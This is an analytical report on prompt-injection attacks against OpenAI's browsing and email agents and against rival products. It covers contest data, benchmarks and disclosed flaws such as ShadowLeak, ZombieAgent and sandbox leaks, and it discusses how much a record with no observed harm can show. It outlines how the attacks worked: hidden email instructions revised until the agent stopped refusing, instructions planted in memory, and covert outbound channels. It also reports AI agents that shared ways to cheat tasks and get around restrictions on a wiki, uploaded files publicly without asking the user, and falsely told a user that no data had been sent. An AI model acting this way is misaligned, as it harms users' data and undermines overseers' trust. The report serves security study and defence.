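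The results are less damaging to OpenAI's newer training methods. Nasr and colleagues write that training gives meaningful protection only if someone keeps improving the attacks while the model trains, and then only against the types of attack used. OpenAI later trained its agents this way, against automated attackers. Nasr and colleagues also found that people were better attackers than machines. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. Machines may have overtaken people since, because GPT-Red easily outdid OpenAI's human testers.

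### Public competitions

Gray Swan, whose attacks OpenAI later used to test GPT-6 Astra, ran a much larger contest with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI was one of the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models between 8 March and 6 April 2025. Each model acted as an agent with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, and participants tried to make it break its rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records.

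Participants succeeded in more than 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%, and every model failed repeatedly. Direct attacks, in which the participant talked to the agent, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect attacks, which hid instructions in something the agent read, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and in 36.8% when the aim was a forbidden action. The rates per session are higher than the rate per attempt partly because a session could presumably include many attempts.

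For an agent that reads email, the gap between direct and indirect attacks matters more than either rate. Much of a chatbot's safety training concerns what its own user might ask for, and the contest results suggest that this training did not carry over well to text from strangers. The organisers also tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. The models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules with one attempt per rule, and most broke nearly all of them with ten.

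Gray Swan's next contest tested agents more like the ones OpenAI sells, and OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper about it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 indirect attack attempts against 13 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an agent checking for urgent email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

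Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's models were among the more resistant. Eight of the scenarios resembled the work of Operator or Atlas. In these, the agent used screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard on booking sites and approval pages, and the hostile text appeared in places such as advertisements and sidebars. Attacks in these eight scenarios succeeded 3.13% of the time.

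Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to a single message, because participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to cause. A stranger emailing a ChatGPT user would not have this information. Most of the models also ran with reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to fool.

An attack counted as a success only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user, which lowers the measured success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those. If an agent sends a file to a stranger, the stranger has the file whether or not the agent's summary mentions it, although a user who finds out is better off than one who never does.

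Many attacks also worked on models other than the ones they were designed for. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, and one template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This is a problem for OpenAI's rapid response, which depends on noticing new attacks among its own users. An attacker can develop an attack on another company's model, where OpenAI can't see it, and then use it on ChatGPT.

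### A benchmark from 2026

*INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, tests a wider range of models with prepared attacks. In more than 21,000 runs without added defences, an AI judge counted 19.6% of the attacks as successful. That is about a quarter higher than the 15.4% counted by a simpler automatic check, so the reported success rate depends partly on how success is judged.

The AI judge counted attacks as successful in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model. The lower rate doesn't necessarily make GPT-5-Nano a safer choice for an agent, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 didn't face all the same attacks as it did, and a weak model may fail to carry out an attacker's instructions for the same reasons it fails at other work.

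OpenAI's own results were often worse than these. In its harder test of search results and function calls, about 30% of attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, more than twice the rate in *INFUSE*. The attacks differ, so the two figures don't conflict, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI's published tests were no easier than everyone else's.

All of these experiments tested models without the extra safeguards of a complete product. But a product also has previews, memory and code environments that can leak data even if the model behaves well, and only attacks on the product itself can find those leaks.

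### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

The best-documented attack on a live OpenAI product exploited deep research's permission to read email. Deep research could search a user's Gmail and open web pages, so it had all three parts of Willison's trifecta. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the security company made deep research leak an employee's name and address from a test mailbox. Radware apparently used the restructuring email that OpenAI later gave as its example of social engineering. The instructions in the email could be hidden from a human reader, and the user didn't have to open it or click anything.

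The first attempts failed because the agent recognised plain requests to send personal data as malicious and refused them. The researchers then studied the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, and revised the email until the attack worked every time in repeated tests.

OpenAI reported a rate of 50% for its example. The two rates don't necessarily conflict, because Radware wrote several versions and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report.

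ShadowLeak used an outbound channel that OpenAI had not closed. OpenAI already restricted the addresses from which ChatGPT could load images, but Radware found no similar restriction on the pages the agent could open. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network would have seen nothing unusual.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, Radware had not seen anyone exploit it. Radware had a commercial reason to make the danger sound serious, because it used its report to advertise a product for protecting agents, but OpenAI confirmed the flaw.

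Similar attacks worked on other connectors. Also in August 2025, researchers demonstrated that one hostile document could make ChatGPT leak data from a linked Google Drive. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of AI incidents, describes a demonstration, but its AI-generated explanation treats the flaw as if someone had exploited it to cause harm. Counting catalogue entries could therefore easily overestimate how many people prompt injection has harmed.

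In September, within two months of the ShadowLeak fix, Radware's Zvika Babo reported a second group of flaws, which he called ZombieAgent. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reported that they affected connectors for Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. By then ChatGPT refused to add data to a web address, which would have stopped attacks like ShadowLeak. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* explains that Babo found a way to leak information without the agent altering an address. Like the 12 published defences, this one failed against an attack designed to get around it.

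TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* lists a version of ZombieAgent that stored the attacker's instructions in ChatGPT's memory, where they could affect later conversations, and another that used the victim's inbox to spread to other people. OpenAI had said it worried that attackers might extract data from ChatGPT agent's memory, but ZombieAgent showed that they might also want to plant instructions there.

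### Atlas in its first week

Researchers began publishing attacks on Atlas within hours of its launch on 21 October 2025. In one, hidden text in a Google Docs file made the browser's assistant print a slogan instead of the summary its user had requested. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks* that the news site The Register reproduced the result. The attack used only the assistant's permission to read a page, and its effect was harmless.

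Another demonstration used the agent's permission to click. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes a web page whose buttons replaced the user's clipboard contents with a malicious link when the agent clicked them. A user who later pasted the link might end up on a fake login page. The separate clipboard that OpenAI gave the agent a week after launch should have stopped this attack.

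NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for AI agents, found that Atlas could mistake a malformed link in its address bar for a request typed by the user. The user had to paste the link first, according to Futurism's *Barred Out*. Atlas would then trust the attacker's text as if the user had written it, which is more than it normally trusts text from a web page.

The most serious claim came from LayerX, a browser security company. On 27 October it reported that a hostile website could use a person's existing ChatGPT login to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and that these might later run the attacker's code. The flaw affected ChatGPT in any browser, but Atlas users were more exposed because Atlas kept them logged in by default. LayerX withheld the technical details to protect users, so other researchers could not check how far the attack could go.

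These reports appeared within about a week of the launch, too early for most of them to record a fix. None described a theft from a real user. But they show that Atlas's agent obeyed text from strangers, as OpenAI had warned it might, and that ordinary browser flaws could give such text another way to reach the agent. Johann Rehberger, who researches these attacks, told The Register that OpenAI's controls made exploitation "more challenging", but that carefully written web pages could still make Atlas use its tools for an attacker.

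LayerX later built a web page around a puzzle game in which normal rules didn't apply, and led the agent from the game to a mock code repository, where it copied out login credentials. In *BioShocking AI*, Underhill (2026) reports that the trick worked on all six tools LayerX tried, including Atlas. The relevant permission was signed-in browsing, since a real attacker could have led the agent to any account open in the browser. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers*, LayerX told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 October 2025, and none of the other five companies whose browsers or plugins it tested had successfully fixed it by the time LayerX published.

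### Leaks from closed environments

The main reports of 2026 concerned environments that data was not supposed to be able to leave. ChatGPT can run code on a user's files in an isolated environment, which OpenAI described as unable to send requests to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) shows that the environment could still look up website addresses, and that an attacker could use those lookups to send information out.

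In Check Point's demonstration, a customised version of ChatGPT posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms. The researchers' server received the patient's name along with ChatGPT's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

ChatGPT gave the wrong answer because the model, like the user, treated the environment as sealed. It didn't recognize that the lookups could send data, so it didn't refuse or ask for confirmation. OpenAI intends its software limits and the model's trained habits to back each other up, but here a mistake in the software also kept the model from being cautious.

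The victim first had to paste in a prompt from the attacker or open the attacker's custom version of ChatGPT. This is a weaker protection than it seems, because people often copy prompts from websites, but the attack couldn't arrive uninvited as an email can. OpenAI finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks*, a profile of the product by the security company Adversa AI, claims that Check Point "forced" the patch, but Check Point Research itself writes that OpenAI had already found the underlying problem.

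Later in the year, Check Point got data out of ChatGPT despite Lockdown Mode, the setting OpenAI had designed to block leaks whatever the model did. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's previews of interactive web content could send out the user's chats if the content was specially written to do so. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

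The bypass weakens the promise of Lockdown Mode, because the people who relied on the mode had no way of knowing about the open channel until September. It doesn't refute the idea behind the mode, since engineers can close an open channel once someone finds it.

Some attacks didn't need to mislead the model. The company Parameter Labs found that a shared ChatGPT link could take private data from a signed-in user who opened it, or act in that user's name. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, traces this to a chain of conventional web flaws, again starting in the previews. In July, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, had reported that a single phishing link could lead to malicious agents inside a company's workspace. Web flaws like these are as old as web applications, but each new permission increases what an intruder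 can do with a stolen ChatGPT session. In 2023 an intruder could mostly read old chats, but by late 2026 they might also reach a mailbox, a company's files and a dot that acts for its owner.

### Repair times

| Attack | Permission involved | Harm shown | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Reading email and opening web pages | A name and address left a test mailbox | Early August 2025, about seven weeks after the report |
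| ZombieAgent | Connectors and memory | Data theft, lasting instructions and spread by email | 16 December 2025, 11 to 15 weeks after the report |
| LayerX's puzzle game | Signed-in browsing in Atlas | The agent copied credentials from a mock repository | Between 30 October 2025 and June 2026 |
| Code sandbox leak | Running code on chats and files | A patient's name and medical assessment left a test chat | 20 February 2026 |
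| Lockdown Mode bypass | Showing interactive previews | Chat data left a protected session | 18 September 2026 |
| Shared-link takeover | Showing interactive previews to a signed-in user | Access to private data and actions in the user's name | By 31 October 2026 |

No real victim is publicly known in any of these cases.

OpenAI can update a monitor quickly, and it once updated Operator's in a day. The two repairs with known starting dates took weeks or months, probably because they required changing how the product worked. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept adding permissions. It launched ChatGPT agent, which had a browser and a Gmail connector, a month after Radware reported ShadowLeak, which OpenAI had not yet fixed. It released Atlas while it was still fixing ZombieAgent.

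The overlap doesn't prove that the new products had the same flaws. Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak in deep research, and ChatGPT agent may have had protections that deep research lacked. Software companies also often release new products with unrepaired bugs, relying on researchers to keep quiet until the bugs are fixed. This works as long as nobody else finds them. OpenAI and Check Point independently found the same problem in the code sandbox, and a criminal could have found it too.

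### OpenAI's replies

After ShadowLeak, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Record that researchers often test the company's systems in adversarial ways and "we welcome their research as it helps us improve". In its December 2025 post on Atlas, OpenAI said protection gets stronger through testing real systems under pressure, reacting to failures and shipping fixes. It also pays for reports through bug bounties, including one for prompt injection and data theft by agents.

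Good evidence supports this view. OpenAI repaired every flaw in the table, and it was the only company to fix the puzzle-game attack. It also drew a general lesson about design from the restructuring email. A company that had not released its agents would probably have learned this later.

OpenAI can also fairly point out that many demonstrations, like the slogan in Atlas, did no harm. They show that hostile text can steer the agent, but not whether the remaining safeguards would stop something worse. Making a model print a few words is much easier than making it send someone's address to a stranger. When Radware tried to do that, the safeguards stopped its first attempts, but it got past them after a few rounds of revision.

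OpenAI can learn about flaws through disclosure only if researchers choose to look for them and tell OpenAI first. Parameter Labs received $5,000 for reporting a flaw that attackers could use to take over accounts, a sum Willison thought "a bit cheap". The people most able to find the next such flaw may be able to earn more by exploiting it than by reporting it.

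## What the absence of observed harm can show

No real victim is publicly known in any of the attacks that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT and Atlas. Someone could take this as a reason to relax the agents' limits. A great many people have used the agents, nobody seems to have suffered serious harm, and so the limits were probably stricter than necessary. The argument depends on three premises:

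1. If the risk were high, it would have caused serious harm by now.
2. Somebody would have noticed the harm and made it public.
3. The agents' past use resembles their use under the wider permission.

### How far OpenAI relies on this argument

OpenAI has not made the argument this plainly in its main posts on prompt injection. It came closest in November 2025, when it wrote that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers". But in the same sentence it predicted that attackers would put significant time and resources into the technique, which is a reason to prepare for attacks rather than to relax a limit.

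In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that the attacks it sees against ChatGPT usually try to make it send secret information from a conversation to a third party. It said that in most of the cases "we're aware of", the attack fails because the model refuses. OpenAI didn't say how many cases there were or how many came from researchers. It also can't count thefts that nobody notices, so the true share of attacks that fail may be lower. OpenAI's main argument was based on limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, which doesn't depend on past attacks having failed.

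OpenAI may also use this inference in iterative deployment. A lack of complaints from users may have helped persuade the company to release later agents more widely and to drop watch mode, but it hasn't explained what it learned from deployment.

### A million tasks may contain only a hundred attacks

The arithmetic for OpenAI's email tests of dots also applies to everyday use. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without causing harm, its highest plausible rate of harm (the 95% upper bound) is about 3/*n*. At that rate, the chance of completing all *n* tasks without causing harm would be (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ, or about 5%.

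If no harm is observed in a million tasks, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3 per million tasks. But a task tests the agent's resistance to attack only if the agent reads something hostile. If one task in 10,000 includes an attack, the million tasks contain only 100 such tests, and the bound is 3% of attacks. If people notice only a tenth of harms, that 3% applies only to noticed harm, and up to 30% of attacks could cause harm.

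| Assumption | Attacks in a million tasks | 95% upper bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Every task tests the agent, and people notice every harm | Not counted separately | 3 per million tasks |
| One task in 10,000 meets an attack, and people notice every harm | 100 | 3% of attacks |
| One task in 10,000 meets an attack, and people notice a tenth of harms | 100 | 30% of attacks |

A clean record is some evidence that an average user currently faces little danger. Even in the last row, attacks are so rare that they harm at most about 30 users per million tasks, a risk many people would accept for a useful agent. But that figure depends on attacks staying rare. If they reached one task in 100 and succeeded 30% of the time, the agent would cause harm in 3,000 of every million tasks, and its earlier record would not have revealed that risk.

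### What surveys of the web have found

A survey of the public web suggests that the assumed rate of one in 10,000 is reasonable for ordinary browsing. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After reviewing the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they counted 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or one page in about 124,000. An agent that opened 12 random pages per task would meet such a page about once in 10,000 tasks.

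Agents don't open pages at random, though. An attacker who wants to mislead shopping agents will put instructions on product pages, so a user who shops with an agent might encounter attacks much more often than the average suggests.

Most of the injections were also harmless to a user's accounts. Khodayari and colleagues used two other search services to bring their collection to about 15,000 injections. The most common template was an instruction for AI models to return random numbers, and another was a request for a story. Roughly 1,500 injections were meant to improve someone's reputation, 4,000 to protect a site's content from AI systems, and 3,000 to expose automated visitors.

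Website operators wrote about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. User comments and other posts accounted for less than 2%, so in October 2025 there appear to have been few hostile reviews on trustworthy sites, which are a weakness in OpenAI's advice on signed-in browsing. About 70% of all the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. An agent that works only from screenshots would never see those, but one with a text browser might.

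Few of the injections worked in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. A model that only summarises can do little damage, so these rates don't measure how often an agent would send an email or make a purchase for an attacker.

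The survey also gives reason to doubt that attacks are independent, because 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Suppose 100 attacks came from only five templates, each of which either always works on a particular agent or never does. A clean record would then amount to five trials and be compatible with up to 45% of such templates working.

Google ran a similar search on several versions of Common Crawl, each containing two to three billion pages. It searched for common phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were attempts to steal data, and some were commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these were mostly experiments or pranks by individual website authors.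 It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods for stealing data that researchers had published in 2025.

This supports OpenAI's statement that few attackers had taken up prompt injection. But Google also found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, and expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Google didn't give the number of cases, so the rise may be from a very low level.

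Several attacks on ChatGPT arrived through email or private documents, which neither survey covers, and Common Crawl omits most social media. Searching for known phrases also misses attacks that read like ordinary business writing, such as the restructuring email that OpenAI published, which never told the model to ignore its instructions.

OpenAI reported that most attacks on ChatGPT try to steal data, but the surveys found very few such attempts. People who attack ChatGPT may use channels the surveys don't cover, or many of OpenAI's cases may come from researchers. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to how often a dot that reads email all day will meet an attack.

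A search of web pages would also have missed a recent case involving the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer's AI agent was making ordinary queries through the company's official command-line tool when some of them returned instructions instead of answers. The instructions were to send the computer's login name, its public IP address, the developer's email address, the agent's task and the instructions it was working under.

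The developer found that the text came back only if a request carried the tool's exact identifier. A small change to the identifier produced an ordinary error, so a web crawler would have found nothing unusual. Alibaba Cloud said it had used the prompt to investigate suspected automated abuse and would stop sending such prompts. A user following OpenAI's advice to keep signed-in agents to very trusted sites might well have trusted a large cloud provider's own tool.

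### Would anyone have noticed?

The developer noticed the prompt because his queries had stopped working. He sent none of the information, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had, but Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any. If the service had answered his queries correctly and added its request at the end, he might never have noticed the request.

The victim of a successful theft could have even less evidence of it. The ShadowLeak attack sent the data out from OpenAI's servers, and in Check Point's demonstration ChatGPT told the user that it had sent nothing. Someone whose address leaks this way may get a convincing scam call a month later and have no reason to connect it with an email their agent summarised.

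Public evidence about consumer agents comes mainly from people who set out to break them. Four research teams did so within ten days in July 2026, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). When Atlas launched, Willison expected the next few months to show how well its protections worked. Atlas closed ten months later, and most of the public evidence still came from demonstrations and OpenAI's own tests. This could mean that thefts were rare, or that few victims traced a theft to an agent.

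Unwanted behaviour by AI agents can go unnoticed for a long time, even in public. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki. OpenAI was running these agents itself, not providing them to customers, and nobody had hijacked them with a prompt injection. The agents used the wiki as a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions.

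The incident dated from May 2026, and two outside researchers found the edits in late August by searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. By then OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks, but the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it on 4 September, according to Fortune (2026). Once people knew what to look for, they found activity on other sites, which Fortune soon reported, including nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Anyone could read those pages, but an email sent from a private mailbox leaves no public trace.

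OpenAI has since begun to disclose more. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises six further incidents that the company published on 16 September. In one, models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting services without asking the user, in October and in January. In another, agents that had been told to use only local files put a workbook on public hosting services so that other agents could retrieve it. Neither case involved an attacker. The first became public eight to eleven months after the uploads.

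Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations, will take longer. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company was doing this voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards. The procedure is an improvement, but its deadlines can't help until someone notices an incident.

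The procedure covers misbehaviour by OpenAI's models. It is less clear whether it also covers cases in which a user's agent obeyed a stranger's email, since the stranger tricked the model. In its posts on prompt injection, OpenAI has not published how many attacks its agents face, how many its monitors stop, or how many users lose data or money.

Regulators may know more than the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that a European code gives AI providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the authorities, not the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also provides for external reporting of critical safety incidents, but it ranks large risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.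 The theft of a single bank statement might not have to be reported under either the code or the framework.

### A record earned under tighter limits

Even a complete record would describe the agents only with the permissions they had at the time. The security company Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, considers a browser assistant that can only summarise to be low-risk, but calls an agent that can send emails, run commands or make payments "a high-impact target".

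More permissions also attract more attackers. Google expects criminals to weigh the resources an attack takes against its likely reward, and thinks prompt injection used to offer little because AI systems often failed to carry out harmful actions reliably. An agent that can pay by card offers a better reward. Attackers may therefore have ignored earlier agents because their permissions were limited, so a clean record from that period doesn't show that the limits were unnecessary.

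A clean record also doesn't show which safeguard prevented harm. If hidden text misled Operator a hundred times on email sites, and a user in watch mode noticed and stopped it each time, OpenAI would record no harm. It would also record no harm if the model ignored every attack and users never had to intervene. Removing watch mode would be dangerous in the first case but sensible in the second, so OpenAI would need to know how often users stopped the agent and why.

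Past performance can also make an agent look worse than it now is. GPT-6 Astra resisted far more attacks than its predecessors did, and dots have a separate check that Operator lacked. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a better model needs less supervision, but its evidence would be the test results. The years of use without observed harm would add little to that evidence.

### Normalization of deviance

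Johann Rehberger, a researcher who commented on Atlas's early flaws, thinks AI companies already make this mistake. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies let unreliable models take consequential actions, find that it usually goes well, and gradually drop human oversight. In Rehberger's words, they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison also worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused economic harm serious enough to make headlines.

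The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance", and her best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA knew the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were not performing as intended. It repeatedly judged them against what it had last accepted instead of its original standard. Each change seemed small, but by 1986 NASA was accepting a far greater risk than its cautious 1977 standard would have allowed.

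OpenAI dropped watch mode's supervision in a somewhat similar way, in two modest steps and without giving a reason.

The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in other ways. NASA kept flying with a fault it knew about, whereas OpenAI repaired the specific flaws that researchers reported, kept telling users that prompt injection was unsolved, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. OpenAI has also never published an attack success rate that it would refuse to accept. Without that standard, neither OpenAI nor its critics can show whether it has drifted.

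OpenAI's supporters can reply that nobody can prove most software safe. Browsers and email programs have always contained undiscovered flaws, and a rule that demanded proof would have kept them from the public. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor rejects the idea that a defender's job is to eliminate every vulnerability. Defenders can make attacks less worthwhile while vulnerabilities remain, by reducing what an attacker can reach, making flaws harder to exploit and detecting intrusions quickly. By this reasoning, stopping 99% of attacks can be good enough if the remaining 1% do users little harm and OpenAI discovers them quickly.

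That is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect safety, but Rehberger's complaint is about companies that mistake luck for security. To answer it, OpenAI needs to know how much harm the remaining attacks do. OpenAI has compared prompt injection to scams, which nobody has fully solved either, but The Decoder called the comparison misleading. Losses from scams are certainly easier to count. Bank customers dispute payments they don't recognise, which gives banks a running measure of fraud, but a user whose agent leaks a file gets no statement listing the leak.

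A small first release is easier to justify because it limits how many people a mistake can harm, but it also limits how much the company can learn about attacks. If 10,000 subscribers each give an agent ten tasks, and one task in 10,000 encounters an attack, the agents will encounter about ten attacks. Even if people noticed every harm, a record of no harm would be compatible with one attack in four succeeding. A trial of that size with no observed harm is therefore weak evidence for offering the same permission to everyone.

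### Data that would support the inference

A company that wants to use a clean record as evidence of safety first has to count the attacks its agents encounter. OpenAI is well placed to do this. In December 2025 it described looking for attacks "across our global footprint", and its monitors can also catch people who use its platform to develop prompt injections. It could publish the number of attacks its monitors found per million tasks, separately for web pages, email and connected apps, and whether the model, the monitor or the user stopped each one. That last detail would show whether a limit such as watch mode was stopping any attacks.

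Harms and near misses also need to be counted. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that did or could have caused harm. By that definition, if the agent attached a private file to an email to a stranger, it would count as an incident even if the user cancelled the email before it was sent. Near misses are more common than thefts, so counting them would give OpenAI an earlier warning.

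Audits would help estimate how many harms people miss. Reviewers could examine a random sample of finished tasks, plus extra tasks in which the agent read a stranger's text and then sent something out. Suppose the audit finds 40 successful attacks, users report ten, and five appear on both lists. The audit found half of the attacks that users reported. If it also found about half of the rest, there were about 80 attacks in total, and about 35 were on neither list. The real number could be higher, because attacks that are hard for users to spot may be hard for reviewers to spot too.

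Better detection greatly reduces how much experience a company needs to show that attacks rarely cause harm. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks cause harm, it would need 3,000 attacks with no observed harm if people notice a tenth of harms, but only 600 if they notice half. At one attack per 10,000 tasks, it would need 30 million tasks in the first case and six million in the second.

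OpenAI could also plant harmless attacks in the live product, for users who agree to take part, and count how many mislead the agent and how many its monitors detect. This would give it enough trials without waiting for real attacks. Audits would require people or software to look at private email and files, so they would need consent and strict limits. Publishing the totals carries less risk, since an attacker would learn little from the number of past attacks that worked without seeing the attacks themselves.

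## How Anthropic, Google and Perplexity staged the same permissions

Three other companies gave agents access to people's browsers at about the same time as OpenAI. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released its Comet browser in July 2025. Anthropic began testing a Chrome extension in August, and Google added an agent to Chrome in January 2026. All three agents could work in accounts where the user was already signed in, and none of the companies had solved prompt injection. But the companies differed in who could use the agent first, which sites it could open, and what test results they published before admitting more people.

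### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic first offered its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers to Max, its $100-to-$200-a-month plan, and opened a waitlist for everyone else, according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. The company asked for testers whose work was not sensitive or safety-critical. Claude could not open financial, adult or piracy sites. It was supposed to ask before it published anything, bought anything or shared personal data, although users could try an experimental autonomous mode in which it asked less often.

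Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reported results from 123 test cases, covering 29 attack scenarios, with autonomous mode on. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case before the safeguards, an email asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking. On a smaller set of browser-specific attacks, such as invisible form fields, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

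An agent that obeys one attack in nine isn't ready for the public, and Anthropic said it wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. That condition is vague, but OpenAI has not published any such condition for prompt injection. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks. Two days earlier, he had predicted that nobody could build an agentic browser extension safely.

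Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025, after three months. It had tested the new version with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time. Anthropic wrote that these improvements had informed its decision to expand access, and that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

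The August safeguards made little difference in the same test. Opus 4.5 failed 7.6% of the time with them and 8.0% of the time with no safeguards at all. In the August test, they had seemed to halve the attacks' success rate. The pilot's users therefore probably had less protection than the first results suggested, which is a good argument for having limited the pilot to 1,000 users.

On 18 December Anthropic extended access to its other paid plans. This time it cited "months of real-world testing" but gave no new attack rate. It has not said how many attacks the testers encountered. The original 1,000 testers probably encountered very few, so Anthropic still had to rely mostly on its own tests.

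### Harder attacks on the same safeguards

In February 2026 Anthropic published results from a harder test, in which Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that, with safeguards on, attackers who had 200 attempts got through 57.1% of the time. The test covered general computer use, not the Chrome extension, but Anthropic had opened the extension to every paid plan only seven weeks earlier.

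Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its Chrome extension was generally available. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports a new test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Anthropic also ran this test on Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards from November 2025, and 16.7% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic had considered roughly the same protection good enough for all Max subscribers when an earlier test showed a 1.4% attack success rate.

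The two figures come from different attacks and slightly different settings, so they mean that the November test was too easy, not that the extension got worse. OpenAI had the same experience with GPT-5.2. Anthropic deserves credit for retesting the old version and publishing the result, which few companies would do voluntarily.

Newer models did far better on the August test. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. These results depended on two safeguards outside the model: probes that scan web pages for planted instructions, and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request before the action runs. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that in an earlier test of 129 scenarios, Opus 5 failed 3.7% of the time without these safeguards and never with them.

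Anthropic's September test of Fable 5.1 is too little evidence to call browser attacks a solved problem. The test reused attacks that Anthropic had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Across 110 browser scenarios, Fable 5.1 failed in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them. Of the 29 failures, 21 came after another of Anthropic's safety filters had passed the work to an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

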